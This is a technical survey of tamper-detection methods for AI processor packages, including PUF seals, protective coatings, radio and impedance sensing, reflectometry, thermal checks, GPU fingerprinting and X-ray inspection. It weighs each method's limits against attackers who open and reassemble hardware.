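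The study simulated tampering instead of tearing, heating or refilling real samples and photographing them again. Real adhesive may stretch, crack or trap dust in ways the program didn't generate. The simulation also left out an attacker who lifts the film in one piece. The table of distances stays the same when the whole pattern shifts or rotates, which helps when the camera is slightly misaligned, but a film moved intact to another package would also pass. The gold pattern is also nearly flat, so its security depends on the difficulty of placing many particles accurately, and Bauder thought forgers could eventually copy any flat pattern.

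The 97.6 per cent accuracy figure counts both false alarms and misses as errors. If the error rate were the same for intact and tampered units, 300 inspections of a fleet with 1 per cent tampering would produce about seven false alarms and detect about three tampered units. The simulation deliberately used severe wear, so a real system might do better.

Coverage is a bigger practical problem. Each image shows an area of about 88 by 66 micrometres, so photographing the whole edge of a 70-by-105-millimetre package would take roughly 4,000 images side by side, at 1,500-fold magnification. Patches at a few points would take fewer images, but an attacker could cut between them. *Self-assembled physical unclonable function labels based on plasmonic coupling* (2023) addresses a different problem, that earlier labels often contained too few particles, or particles that looked too alike, to be complex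 enough for security. Its design uses folded DNA to place metal particles in dense random groups, which inexpensive 3D-printed equipment can read.

### Under a lid and a cold plate

An inspector needs a clear view to read any of these patterns. In an AI processor like Rubin, the cold plate covers the lid, so photographing the top means shutting down the machine, draining or disconnecting the cooling and removing the plate. A patch across the lid's edge could stay visible from the side, if the tray leaves room for a camera to return to within a millimetre of the same place. Patches could also go on the screws that hold the cold plate. An inspector could read them without dismantling anything, and they would show whether someone had removed the plate, but not whether they had also opened the package. Since technicians remove cold plates for ordinary service, these patches need a record of every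 authorised replacement.

A determined attacker will get through a resin coating, so its fingerprint helps only if the attacker can't restore it afterwards. According to *Tamper Resistance*, scraping epoxy off a circuit should in theory damage the components, but in practice "it's just a matter of patience". In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose a battery-powered chip in a Vasco security token while the circuit was live, even though the epoxy contained protective wires.

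A fingerprint reader inside the package removes the need for a clear view from outside and lets the chip check its own covering each time it starts. Because no outside inspector is involved, a distant customer has to trust the chip's result.

### A coating that the chip measures from below

In *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*, Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues (2006) describe such a system, built at Philips, that uses electrical measurements instead of light. They sprayed the chip with a very hard, chemically resistant coating containing particles of titanium dioxide and titanium nitride. The particles differ in size, shape and electrical properties, so the coating's capacitance (its ability to store charge) varies from place to place. Comb-shaped sensors in the chip's top metal layer measure this capacitance. The coating also absorbs light from infrared to ultraviolet, so an attacker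 can't simply look through it.

Earlier protective coatings had sensors that only checked whether the coating was present, and an attacker could rewire the chip with a focused ion beam to make the check pass. Tuyls and colleagues instead derive a key from the coating's measured values, so there is no yes-or-no signal to fake. If the key is wrong, the chip shuts down permanently.

To measure a sensor, a circuit on the chip connects it to an oscillator, whose frequency depends on the capacitance, and counts the clock cycles that pass in 1,024 oscillations. The circuit also takes a count *C*₀ with no sensor connected and a count *C*ref from a reference sensor. The value for sensor *i* is

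(*C*ᵢ − *C*₀) / (*C*ref − *C*₀)

Changes in temperature and supply voltage affect the numerator and the denominator in nearly the same proportion, so they largely cancel out.

The group tested 36 chips with 30 measuring sensors each. The spread between chips was about 19 times the noise in repeated measurements, so the group could take three bits from each sensor, or 90 bits per chip. Fingerprints from different chips differed in half their bits on average, while repeated readings of one chip had fewer than four errors. Correcting those errors uses some of the bits, and the group estimates that a 128-bit key would need 174, or 58 sensors at three bits each. Finer particles would increase the information in a coating. Skoric, Maubach and colleagues (2006), in *Information-theoretic analysis of coating PUFs*, calculated that it grows with the number of particles *n* that fit between the plates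 of a sensor, in proportion to √*n* (log *n*)^(3/2).

To test an attack on real hardware, the group used a beam of gallium ions to make two holes in the six-micrometre coating of one chip, each 100 micrometres square and 1.5 micrometres deep. Neither hole reached the chip, but 14 of the 90 bits changed, partly because ions lodged in the coating and affected sensors further away. A narrower hole, 15 micrometres square and 4 micrometres deep, changed the reading of the sensor beneath it nearly as much.

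Tuyls and colleagues also considered an attacker who drills through the coating, lets the chip compute its wrong key and reads that key with a probe. Since most of the bits would still be right, they estimated that only about 2⁵¹ candidates for a 128-bit key would remain. Searching that many was demanding in 2006, but a system that tests a billion candidates a second would finish in about 26 days. A design today would therefore need more sensors or a coating that changes more when damaged.

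A lid doesn't interfere with the measurement, and swapping the coating looks very difficult. The sensors respond to the exact positions of particles in the coating, so even the original coating would have to go back in precisely the same place. In AI processors, the problem is that the die sits face down. The sensors are in the top metal layer, so they miss the backside, as older shields in that layer do. Tuyls and colleagues left open whether the technique could protect the back. The coating also covers only one die, so someone could lift the lid and tap the wires to the memory without disturbing the coating.

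### A camera inside the resin

The glitter PUF, from Delft University of Technology, protects a whole circuit board instead of one die. Moeskops's thesis *Glitter PUF* (2024) describes a small camera and LEDs mounted on the board under transparent resin full of glitter, in a light-tight box. When the device starts, the camera photographs the glitter and software derives the decryption key from the picture. The picture changes if drilling or sawing disturbs the flakes.

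The prototype was a 3D-printed box measuring 100 by 140 by 12 millimetres, with a Raspberry Pi camera and five LEDs. Glitter blocks much of the light, so the best exposures took 40 to 55 seconds with most LED combinations, or 20 to 24 seconds with all five lit. Moeskops averaged 20 pictures to reduce noise, which takes about 15 minutes at 45 seconds each, but suggests in the thesis that six might be enough. An AI server could do this once at start-up, but the process is too slow to detect an attack in progress.

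Temperature caused most of the noise. Moeskops took the box through 23 cycles from 22 °C down to −10 °C and up to 60 °C. The picture drifted during the early cycles and then settled, so the thesis recommends ageing each device through more than 20 cycles before enrolment. It also recommends reading the device at the enrolment temperature. Most of the drift was in the red channel and spread across the picture, while drilling changed all three colours in one region. Moeskops could therefore discard the less stable pixels and check small segments of the picture separately. With the better settings, more than 95 per cent of segments matched after temperature cycling, compared with an average of about 17 per cent after drilling.

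In *Glitter PUF*, a short conference paper on the same prototype, Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues (2025) conclude that the method can detect holes as small as 0.1 millimetres. The thesis gives reason to doubt this. The fine drills were too short to get through the box, so Moeskops drilled first with a 3-millimetre bit. The picture taken after that step already matched the enrolled one about as badly as the picture taken after the 0.1-millimetre drill. When Moeskops used the picture taken after pre-drilling as the reference, the match became clearly worse only from about 1 millimetre. The smallest hole the method can defensibly be said to detect is therefore about 1 millimetre wide, and a probe wire needs a hole only about half that width.

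The drill tests also showed that the glitter spread light less widely than the designers had hoped. Ideally a change anywhere in the box would affect every pixel, but drilling affected one side of the picture and left the other almost unchanged. Moeskops drilled only straight down, directly above the camera. A hole outside the camera's view might go unnoticed, and nobody has measured how well the pattern detects holes there. The results come from one box, so they don't establish how much two boxes would differ.

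A camera sealed inside the package can see the resin whatever lies on top, so a lid doesn't prevent reading. The resin would have to go around the cooling, because 12 millimetres of it between a 2,300-watt processor and its cold plate would block too much heat. Moeskops lists as future work the obvious attack of carefully cutting the resin away, altering the board and putting the same piece back. The attacker would have to realign the piece well enough for the stable pixels to match, and how hard that is hasn't been tested.

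### A beam that shifts as material disappears

*Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages* (Hasan and ElKabbash, August 2026) proposes putting a laser and a row of light detectors inside the package to measure the thickness of a transparent layer above them. The layer is uniform, so the design is a tamper sensor rather than a fingerprint. Its detection threshold is the finest proposed so far, but nobody has built it yet.

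Light travelling in a material with a high refractive index reflects completely when it hits a boundary with a lower-index material at a slanting enough angle. The reflected beam emerges slightly further along the boundary than simple geometry predicts, a displacement known as the Goos-Hänchen shift. A narrow beam is a mixture of waves with slightly different directions, and reflection delays each by a slightly different phase φ. When the waves recombine, the beam has moved sideways by

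*D* ≈ −∂φ/∂*k*ₓ

where *k*ₓ is the part of the wave's spatial frequency that points along the boundary.

In the simplest version of the sensor, the beam reflects from a low-index film, and thinning the film changes the beam's sideways shift by 1.8 nanometres for each nanometre removed. Hasan and ElKabbash increase the sensitivity by adding a high-index sensing layer above the film. The film is thin enough for light to leak across into the sensing layer, reflect off its upper surface and come back. The light travels sideways by 2*t* tan θ on the way, where *t* is the layer's thickness and θ is the angle of the light inside it. If an attacker grinds or etches the layer, *t* falls and the beam lands closer to its starting point. In simulation, the shift rose from 0.96 to 2.24 micrometres as the layer grew to about 250 nanometres, or about 5.3 nanometres of movement per nanometre of thickness.

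The detection limit is the smallest beam movement that the detector can resolve, divided by this sensitivity. Hasan and ElKabbash assume a resolution of 150 nanometres, taken from earlier work on locating the centre of a light spot. The detection limit is then about 28 nanometres for the improved design and 83 for the simple one. A suitable detector can respond in about 10 nanoseconds, but the electronics that process its signal would add to that.

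Hasan and ElKabbash also simulated ordinary disturbances. The reading hardly changed when they varied the refractive indices by more than normal heating would, the laser's wavelength between 1,540 and 1,560 nanometres, or the beam's angle by one degree either way. This holds for layers thinner than about 250 nanometres. A layer near 600 nanometres thick resonates, which makes it much more sensitive to small changes in temperature or wavelength. In simulated drilling, wide holes caused a detectable change at shallow depths, but narrower holes had to go deeper. For openings a few tens of nanometres wide, the scale of a focused ion beam, they suggest adding other sensors on the die.

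The simulations didn't include movement between the laser and the detectors. If warpage shifted one relative to the other by a micrometre, the beam would move as far as if 190 nanometres of the layer had been removed, nearly seven times the estimated detection limit. A real package would need a second beam or some other reference to distinguish warpage from removal of the layer.

The lid is a more basic difficulty. The sensor doesn't need to be viewed from outside, but in the simulation the light reflects completely because there is air above the layer. In an AI package, the thermal interface material and metal above the die would absorb some of the light and change the reflection. An air gap there would block the cooling. The sensor could go at the edge of the package, beside the dies, but then it would protect only that region.

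Replacing the layer may also be easier than replacing a random pattern. Hasan and ElKabbash argue that an attacker would struggle to fake the reflected beam while the laser is running, because its whole intensity profile has to match the calibrated one. With the power off, however, an attacker could remove the layer, tamper with the chip and deposit a new layer of the same material. The next start-up check would measure the expected beam if the new layer's thickness were within about 28 nanometres of the original. Thin-film equipment can achieve that on a flat wafer, but it would be harder on a small area of an opened package. Embedding random particles in the layer would make such a replacement detectable, but would also make the reading noisier.

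## Radio, impedance and reflectometry signatures

A coating takes up space, and a hot package has little to spare. Electrical signatures avoid this problem by using structures already in the machine. A circuit sends a radio wave, a current or a voltage step through these structures and measures the response. Someone who opens the machine moves metal, removes insulation or adds a probe, and any of these can change the response. However, heat, fans and ageing also change it.

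### Radio waves in a closed case

A radio wave inside a metal case bounces off the walls, circuit boards and heat sinks, so a receiver picks up many copies that have travelled different distances. The copies reinforce one another at some frequencies and cancel at others. The strength received at each frequency therefore depends on the position of every metal object in the case.

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, built a tamper sensor on this principle. They put two antennas in a case, sent a signal from one to the other at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and measured how much arrived. One sweep took about a quarter of a second, and they averaged ten. At each frequency they compared the received amplitude *H* with the enrolled amplitude *H*₀:

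*d* = 1 − 2*HH*₀ / (*H*² + *H*₀²)

If the amplitude hasn't changed, *d* is 0, and if it has doubled or halved, *d* is 0.2. The average of *d* over all frequencies is the score that triggers the alarm. Because *d* depends only on the ratio of the amplitudes, frequencies with a strong signal don't outweigh those with a weak one.

A robot imitated a probing attack by lowering metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the sensor reliably detected needles as thin as 0.1 millimetres once they were 16 millimetres deep. A harder test used a Dell rack server with its fans running and its processors cycling between idle and full load about every three hours. The score rose and fell with the load, so Staat and colleagues recorded 300 measurements of the untouched server under varying load before the test and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. Over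 the next ten days, they detected a 1-millimetre needle, 40 millimetres deep, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with no false alarms. With two radio chips costing less than $5 each in place of the laboratory instrument, they detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

They got zero false alarms by setting the threshold just high enough that no reading from the untouched server crossed it. This is a fair way to compare two instruments, but it doesn't predict the false-alarm rate in service. A sensor that completes a check every 2.5 seconds makes about 13 million checks a year, so one false alarm per century would mean one in 1.3 billion checks. Ten days of continuous operation would provide only about 350,000 checks.

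The 117 positions were also the favourable ones. Staat and colleagues left out another 53 that the needle could reach, nearly all because the antennas barely covered them. Coverage was also poor near metal walls. They cite a rule that the region within a quarter of a wavelength of a wall may be insensitive, which is 8 to 37 millimetres at these frequencies. The underside of a server's main board usually lies inside that region, as does nearly everything under a package lid, so this version of the method suits a server or tray better than a package. Staat and colleagues suggest that much higher frequencies might detect changes smaller than a tenth of a millimetre.

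They also treat any loss of power as tampering, because someone could alter the sensor while it is off. The radio therefore needs a battery whenever the machine is unplugged, including during shipping. However, an authorised technician can open the case, close it and enrol it again, which isn't possible with a torn foil.

### Fans and forged signals

A band 7 gigahertz wide overlaps many frequencies that regulators have assigned to other users. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested narrower bands by inserting a 0.3-millimetre needle 20 millimetres into a desktop computer at 250 positions. They detected every insertion with the full 7-gigahertz band, but missed 77 per cent with a 20-megahertz band, about the width of a Wi-Fi channel, because each needle position affects only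 certain frequencies.

Their remedy is a circuit board with 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each can reflect a wave as it is or inverted, so the computer can change how signals travel around the case. Software searches for a setting at which the signals arriving at the receiver nearly cancel. A needle then has a larger effect because it disturbs this cancellation. The search uses no information about where the attacker will probe.

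Drift caused by a single fan can make detection unreliable. With the fan off and the reflectors at random settings, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set a threshold that gave no false alarms and missed 24 per cent of the needles. When they switched the fan on, 83 per cent of the readings from the untouched computer triggered the alarm. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms but increased the misses to 77 per cent. They then chose a reflector setting that minimised fluctuations while the fan was running and reset the threshold, which gave no false alarms and 23 per cent misses. That miss rate is still high, but an attacker who didn't know the weak positions would risk discovery at each attempt.

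The reflectors also make the signal harder to forge. Staat and colleagues had assumed that an attacker couldn't work out how a needle would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues considered an attacker who owns an exact replica, measures the needle's effect there, and transmits a signal that cancels it in the real machine. In their calculations from measured data, this brought the score down close to its normal level. If the reflectors are in a random setting that the attacker doesn't know, the attacker's best forgery is an average over many settings. At the most favourable frequencies, fewer than 10 per cent of needles then went unnoticed. Security now depends on keeping the setting secret, which is easier to specify than a case too complicated to copy. The researchers injected the forged signal only in software, which favoured the attacker in one respect, because a real attacker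 would also have to synchronise the signal with the sensor.

### The power supply as a sensor

A processor draws its current through a power-delivery network, which consists of the voltage regulator, the board's copper planes and capacitors, the solder balls, the substrate, any interposer, and the wiring on the die. The network's impedance at a given frequency is the voltage change per ampere of alternating current. The regulator and the large capacitors dominate the impedance at low frequencies, the package at middle frequencies, and the die at high frequencies. A curve of impedance against frequency therefore covers the whole path from the board to the silicon.

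Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, measured the curve from inside a chip. They loaded two kinds of circuit onto an FPGA. One kind switches on and off at a chosen frequency and so draws a pulsing current. The other is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that runs more slowly when the supply voltage sags. If the loop runs at *f*off without the extra current and *f*on with it, the impedance is approximately

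|*Z*| ≈ *V* (*f*off − *f*on) / (*f*off Δ*I*)

where *V* is the supply voltage and Δ*I* the extra current. For example, if the loop slows by 1 per cent when a chip with a 1-volt supply draws one more ampere, the impedance is 10 milliohms. The circuits repeat this at 152 frequencies from 100 hertz to 588 megahertz, which takes a few seconds.

The test boards were Digilent Arty S7 kits with AMD Spartan-7 FPGAs. The group measured each board 105 times before and after a change, and looked for the frequency at which the average impedance had moved most:

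| Change to the board | Largest shift (milliohms) | Frequency of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeat on another day) | 1.67 | 316 MHz |
| Three 470-nanofarad capacitors removed | 3.83 | 1.6 kHz |
| Eight 47-nanofarad capacitors removed | 5.95 | 40 MHz |
| Oscilloscope probe connected | 6.05 | 53 kHz |
| Electromagnetic probe held near the package | 13.65 | 285 MHz |
| Package partly polished away | 18.49 | 431 MHz |
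| Resistor added to the supply line | 52.08 | 588 MHz |

The electromagnetic probe result is the most surprising, because the probe touched nothing. Its metal tip disturbed the fields around the chip enough to shift the curve by eight times the difference between repeat measurements. The polishing result is less relevant to AI processors than it seems, because the group polished down to the metal layers on the chip's front, whereas an AI processor exposes its backside. All these tests took place at room temperature.

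### Taking off the cooler

Mosavirik and Tajik (2024), in *BackMon*, applied the method to a chip mounted face down, an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ made on a 16-nanometre process. They switched off the fan, then removed the fan, the finned heat sink and finally the heat spreader, which exposed the chip's backside. They repeated the experiment at −5, 5, 25 and 45 °C in a thermal chamber. At 25 °C, two sets of readings from the untouched device differed by at most 2.12 milliohms. At every temperature, each step changed the readings clearly more than repeating the measurement on the untouched device did, with most of the change between 100 kilohertz and 10 megahertz.

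Mosavirik and Tajik give two explanations for why the sensor detects the removal of cooling parts that have no electrical connection to the processor's supply. Removing metal changes the electromagnetic surroundings of the board's power planes, and removing cooling makes the chip hotter, which changes the electrical properties of the materials. If the second effect is larger, the sensor is partly measuring temperature, which would explain why switching off the fan was detectable. A failed fan could then trigger the same response as an attack, and an attacker with a good replacement cooler might avoid some of the change.

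The two researchers argue that impedance, unlike temperature, stays almost constant when the computing load changes, but their experiments varied the chamber temperature rather than the load. The heat-spreader signal was also weaker at 45 °C than at −5 °C, which is a concern for a processor that runs hot.

The more serious gap is reassembly. An attacker who wants to avoid detection will alter the package with the power off, when this sensor can't run, and then put everything back. Mosavirik and Tajik argue, plausibly, that new glue will never spread in exactly the same way and that the attacker can't read the enrolled curve, which the chip stores internally, but they didn't refit the parts and measure again. Their paper *ImpedanceVerif* concedes that a restored package could pass if the remaining difference fell below the threshold. Until someone tests reassembly with a lid and fresh thermal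 interface, impedance sensing is better supported for detecting an open package than for detecting one that has been opened and closed.

### Sensing the neighbouring die

In a package with several dies, one die can check the others because they share a power supply. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) tested this on an AMD Virtex UltraScale+ FPGA with three programmable dies and 8 gigabytes of HBM, a layout much closer to an AI processor's. One die holds 32 monitoring blocks, each with a circuit that draws pulsing current and a sensor that detects voltage drops by timing a signal along a chain of logic elements. The signal travels more slowly when the voltage drops. For each check, a verifier picks a random set of current sources, sensors and frequencies, so an attacker can't simply replay a recorded answer from an earlier check.

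From the monitoring die, the group could tell apart different circuits on the adjacent die and two layouts of the same circuit on the furthest die. They could also detect a small added circuit that would leak an encryption key. This work built on *Silicon Echoes* (Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues, 2023), which used impedance to look for altered circuits within a chip.

In the most relevant test, Monfared and colleagues compared a design that used 129 connections between two dies through the interposer with one that used 133, and the readings differed significantly. They added the connections by reconfiguring the FPGA, without opening the package or attaching anything to the interposer. Each extra connection also involves transistors at its ends, so a fine probe on an existing wire might disturb the supply much less. None of the experiments changed the HBM.

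The statistical test also needs care. It flags a difference when the statistic *t* exceeds 4.5 in size. For two sets of *n* readings with the same spread σ, whose averages differ by Δ,

*t* = Δ / (σ√(2/*n*))

With 1,000 readings in each set, a shift of a fifth of σ is enough to trigger an alarm, so the test can find very small alterations but would also respond to equally small drifts. A repeat run of the unaltered encryption circuit stayed below 4.5, which is reassuring for one device over a short period but doesn't show how the test would behave after a year of heating and cooling.

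### Heat, workload and a new board

Mosavirik and colleagues propose several ways to deal with drift. Their formula uses the ratio of two oscillator speeds measured in quick succession, which cancels some of the effect of temperature. The chip can also store enrolled curves for several temperatures and choose the nearest. Finally, it can measure during start-up, before other chips on the same supply begin to draw varying currents. This avoids most of the drift caused by workload but leaves the machine unchecked while it runs.

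Replacing the board is harder to allow for. A package's impedance curve depends partly on the regulator and capacitors beneath it, so moving an intact package to a new board changes much of the curve. Either the sensor has to ignore the frequencies that the board dominates, or someone trusted has to enrol the package again after the repair. Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) note in *Parasitic Circus* that impedance checks of circuit boards rely on a "golden sample", a genuine specimen for comparison. A buyer who receives a machine after it has passed through several hands may not have one.

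Impedance changes may be harder to measure on a large AI processor. If most of Rubin's 2,300 watts came in at about 0.8 volts, the current would be nearly 2,900 amperes. To keep the voltage within 5 per cent when half that current switches on or off, the power network's impedance would have to be about 0.03 milliohms, far below the 1 milliohm that the tool in *ImpedanceVerif* can resolve. A large processor could draw a much larger test current, which would make small impedances easier to measure, and impedance can be higher at some frequencies. But the shifts that Mosavirik and colleagues found on a small FPGA give little indication of how large the shifts would be on a GPU.

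Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor argue in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, that results in electrical tamper detection are hard to compare because researchers usually test each method on attacks of their own choosing. They also know of no comprehensive study of how environment and manufacturing affect the measurements. They recommend first encrypting and authenticating traffic between chips, because encryption works equally well against large and tiny probes, and then using tamper detection for what encryption can't cover. Their advice treats the inside of a chip as reasonable to trust, which is a poor fit for a package with HBM because it contains board-like wiring between separate dies. Following their advice would mean encrypting the memory traffic, which would take considerable computing by Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

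### Timing echoes on a wire

Time-domain reflectometry examines one wire at a time. An instrument sends a fast voltage step down the wire and records what comes back. Wherever the impedance changes from *Z*₀ to *Z*, a fraction of the step reflects:

ρ = (*Z* − *Z*₀) / (*Z* + *Z*₀)

Time-domain reflectometry sends a voltage step down a wire and records the echoes. A break reflects the whole step, a short circuit reflects it inverted, and a uniform wire reflects nothing. The distance to the source of an echo is *vt*/2, where *v* is the step's speed and *t* is the echo's delay, because the step travels there and back. Manufacturing leaves small variations along every wire, so the pattern of faint echoes can serve as a fingerprint. A probe that touches the wire adds an echo.

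The step takes a certain time to rise, and echoes from two nearby points merge if they arrive within that time. The smallest separation that the instrument can resolve is therefore

Δ*x* = *v* *t*ᵣ / 2

where *t*ᵣ is the rise time. In a material with dielectric constant 3.5, the step travels at the speed of light divided by √3.5, or about 160 million metres a second. A step that rises in 35 picoseconds covers 5.6 millimetres in that time, so the resolution is about 2.8 millimetres. At a microbump spacing of 36 micrometres, that is nearly 80 joints in a row. Resolving a single joint would take a step that rises in less than half a picosecond. For comparison, one bit on Rubin's HBM4 interface lasts about 93 picoseconds.

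Coarse resolution doesn't make a probe undetectable. A probe adds a small capacitance *C*, which draws a brief current as the step passes. As long as the echo is small, its size is about

|ρ| ≈ *Z*₀*C* / (2*t*ᵣ)

On a 50-ohm wire with a 35-picosecond step, a 0.1-picofarad probe reflects about 7 per cent of the step. A 0.01-picofarad probe reflects 0.7 per cent, which drift in the wire's own echoes can easily hide. The instrument might therefore detect a probe with relatively high capacitance somewhere along a few millimetres of interposer wiring, but not identify which joint it touched. Detection is harder on the finest interposer wires because their resistance makes the step less sharp as it travels.

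Reflectometry is better suited to the longer traces on a circuit board. Mosavirik and colleagues say it detects devices attached to a chip's input and output lines with high precision, but that it needs custom analogue circuits in the chip and doesn't cover the power network. In an AI package, the most important wires to protect run between the compute dies and memory. Rubin has more than 16,000 of these data lines. A reflectometer would have to share its circuits among them and take readings during gaps in the traffic. An attacker who knew the schedule could probe the lines that weren't being checked.

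### Temperature as a tamper signal

Most processors already have temperature sensors on the die. *Using Embedded Temperature Sensors to Detect Package Tampering* (Chancel et al., 2025) uses such sensors to look for an opened package. The work comes from the University of Montpellier and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and extends an earlier paper on monitoring how a chip sheds heat when it powers up.

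A simple model explains why that moment is useful. Suppose that a chip begins at the temperature *T*₀ of its surroundings and then produces a constant power *P*. Its temperature follows roughly

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ + *PR*(1 − e^(−*t*/*RC*))

where *R* is the thermal resistance between the chip and its surroundings and *C* is the heat that the chip and package absorb per degree. Removing a lid or the plastic above a die changes both *R* and *C*, so it changes how high the temperature climbs and how quickly. If the chip runs the same short program at every start, the workload is known and *P* stays nearly constant. That answers Mosavirik and Tajik's objection that a chip's temperature depends too much on its workload to reveal tampering.

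In a data centre the cooling varies as well. If a die runs 40 degrees above its coolant at 2,300 watts and refitting the cold plate raises *R* by 5 per cent, the die becomes 2 degrees hotter. A slightly slower coolant flow or an ageing thermal interface could do the same. A careful attacker could also restore the original *R* with a fresh interface and the right pressure, and the check would then miss the tampering. A temperature check costs almost nothing to add and would catch a bare die or a missing cold plate, but it is a poor way to detect a well-executed reassembly, and routine cooling maintenance would require a new enrolment.

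### Recognising a GPU is a different problem

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose a fingerprint that needs no new sensor and would help authorities check where AI chips are. A server at a known place can send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The chip normally signs the reply with a stored key, but someone with physical access might extract the key and answer from another machine. The fingerprint would replace the key as the way to identify the chip.

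Tee and Happel's program starts many threads at once across the GPU's processing units, and the threads race to read and increase a shared counter. Tiny differences between chips affect the order in which the threads arrive, which the program records. The idea comes from earlier work by Hohentanner and colleagues. To make the differences between chips stand out from the noise, Tee and Happel add random delays, regular synchronisation and a random choice of which threads compete in each round. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

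*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a related scheme that lets cloud customers check which GPU they have rented. It combines a fingerprint of the die with reply times from many landmarks, and each reply time confines the machine to a circle on the map. One of the 169 landmarks that responded had a physically impossible reply time because its registered location was wrong, so the scheme looks for the position consistent with most of the reply times.

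These fingerprints could expose a substituted GPU, for example if an operator hides one chip and presents another. Like other fingerprints of the die itself, they may stay the same after someone has lifted the lid, and Tee and Happel do not claim to detect this. An inspector could use a fingerprint to find the right enrolment record for a package, but would still need a seal, a mesh or an X-ray comparison to learn whether anyone had opened it.

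## X-ray signatures

A copper lid stops light and radio waves, but much of an X-ray beam passes through it. An inspector can therefore see inside a closed package, even one with no added sensor or coating, and compare the image with the design or with an earlier scan of the same unit.

Comparing an X-ray image with the design reveals added or removed parts, such as an extra wire or a missing capacitor. Harrison and colleagues report that researchers have used X-rays on circuit boards to trace connections, look inside components and find parts hidden between the board's layers. In practice, inspectors usually compare against a trusted sample instead of the design, because datasheets rarely specify a part's appearance closely enough and the permitted tolerances are wide. One sample can serve for a whole production run, but the comparison can't reveal changes smaller than the normal differences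 between genuine units.

When solder melts, it traps bubbles of gas from the flux, the chemical that cleans the metal, and hardens around them. The bubbles, called voids, differ in size and position from joint to joint, and the solder bumps sit slightly off their intended places. Inspectors can use these differences to check a unit against its own enrolled X-ray scan. Anyone who melts the joints to exchange a die will produce a different set of voids.

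### From shadows to a decision

An X-ray source on one side of the package casts a shadow on a detector on the other. A material of thickness *x* lets through the fraction

*I*/*I*₀ = e^(−μ*x*)

where μ, the absorption coefficient, is larger for dense, heavy elements and smaller at higher X-ray energies. At 100 kiloelectronvolts, a 2-millimetre copper lid lets through about 44 per cent of the beam. A tin bump 25 micrometres thick absorbs about 3 per cent, and a gold wire of the same thickness up to 22 per cent. Ten millimetres of copper in a cold plate would let through less than 2 per cent. Raising the energy to 200 kiloelectronvolts gets a quarter of the beam through the plate, but the tin bump then absorbs only 0.6 per cent. For fine detail the cold plate has to come off.

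In a single X-ray image, the joints of a twelve-high memory stack overlap. Computed tomography (CT) separates them by taking thousands of images as the object turns. Software converts each reading to −ln(*I*/*I*₀), the total absorption along that ray, then calculates how much each small cube of the object, or voxel, must absorb to produce those totals. Flat packages are hard to scan with CT because at some angles the rays travel the whole length of the substrate and few get through. Laminography avoids this by tilting the package and turning it in its own plane, but the layers blur together somewhat.

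Next, software has to align the new scan with the old one. If a dense part with a sharp edge absorbs 40 per cent of the beam and the scans are misaligned by a quarter of a pixel, subtracting them leaves a difference of about 10 per cent along that edge, three times the signal of a missing bump. A temperature change alone can cause such an error. A 100-millimetre laminate substrate that expands by 15 millionths per degree grows 15 micrometres when it warms by 10 degrees. The inspector should scan at the enrolment temperature, and the software needs to allow for stretching and bending as well as shifts.

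After subtraction, the software must decide which differences matter. A detector with 4,000 by 4,000 pixels gives 16 million comparisons. If the noise follows a bell curve and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, about 43,000 pixels will cross it on an untouched package. At five standard deviations, only about nine will. Software can also require neighbouring pixels to change together, since random noise seldom produces the clusters of changed pixels that a wire or a new void does.

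### Size, detail and dose

If those 4,000 pixels span a field 100 millimetres wide, each covers 25 micrometres of the package, about the width of a small bump between dies. A scan needs at least two pixels per repeat to show a regular pattern, so bumps 36 micrometres apart blur together. This scan can reveal an added chip or a disturbed solder ball but misses most fine changes between the dies.

Moving the package closer to the source magnifies it, so each pixel covers less and the inspector needs more fields. Finer detail also needs a higher radiation dose. A solder feature of width *s* absorbs roughly the fraction μ*s* of the beam, and counting *N* photons leaves a random error of 1/√*N*. For the feature to stand out by five standard deviations,

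*N* = (5/μ*s*)²

These photons must pass through an area of only *s*², so the dose grows as 1/*s*⁴. Halving the size of the smallest visible detail multiplies the dose by 16.

The table applies this to a package of 70 by 105 millimetres. Its figures are calculated, not measured, for tin features, X-rays of 100 kiloelectronvolts and a perfect detector. The times assume one second per picture and about 6,300 pictures per field, which is full sampling for a detector 4,000 pixels wide.

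| Pixel size | Field width | Fields needed | Scanning time | Minimum dose to the silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 µm | 100 mm | 2 | 3.5 hours | 0.003 gray |
| 5 µm | 20 mm | 24 | 42 hours | 2 gray |
| 2 µm | 8 mm | 126 | 9 days | 75 gray |
| 1 µm | 4 mm | 486 | 35 days | 1,200 gray |

By a rule of thumb in space engineering, an untested commercial chip may start to fail after a dose of 20 to 100 gray. Modern logic often survives much more, because its thin insulating layers trap little charge. Memory needs more caution, since radiation can make DRAM cells lose their contents sooner and can disturb the charge stored in flash. Real doses would also exceed the table's minimum, because X-ray tubes emit many low-energy photons that the chip absorbs before they can contribute to the image. A thin zinc filter removes many of them. Ten yearly scans at 5 micrometres would add up to at least 20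 gray, so a buyer should ask the memory maker for a dose limit before agreeing to a schedule.

The practical compromise is to scan the whole package coarsely and a few areas closely. If the inspector picks 6 of the 24 fields at random for close scans, an alteration confined to one field has a 25 per cent chance of being in a scanned one. The time would be better spent on places an attacker must cross, such as the lid's edge, if the designer has put features worth scanning there.

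The software may still miss the alteration. Harrison and colleagues would like researchers to state the probability that a method catches a particular attack. Buyers of X-ray inspection for packages should ask for the same figure, measured on altered and unaltered units of the same model.

### Implants in resold hardware wallets

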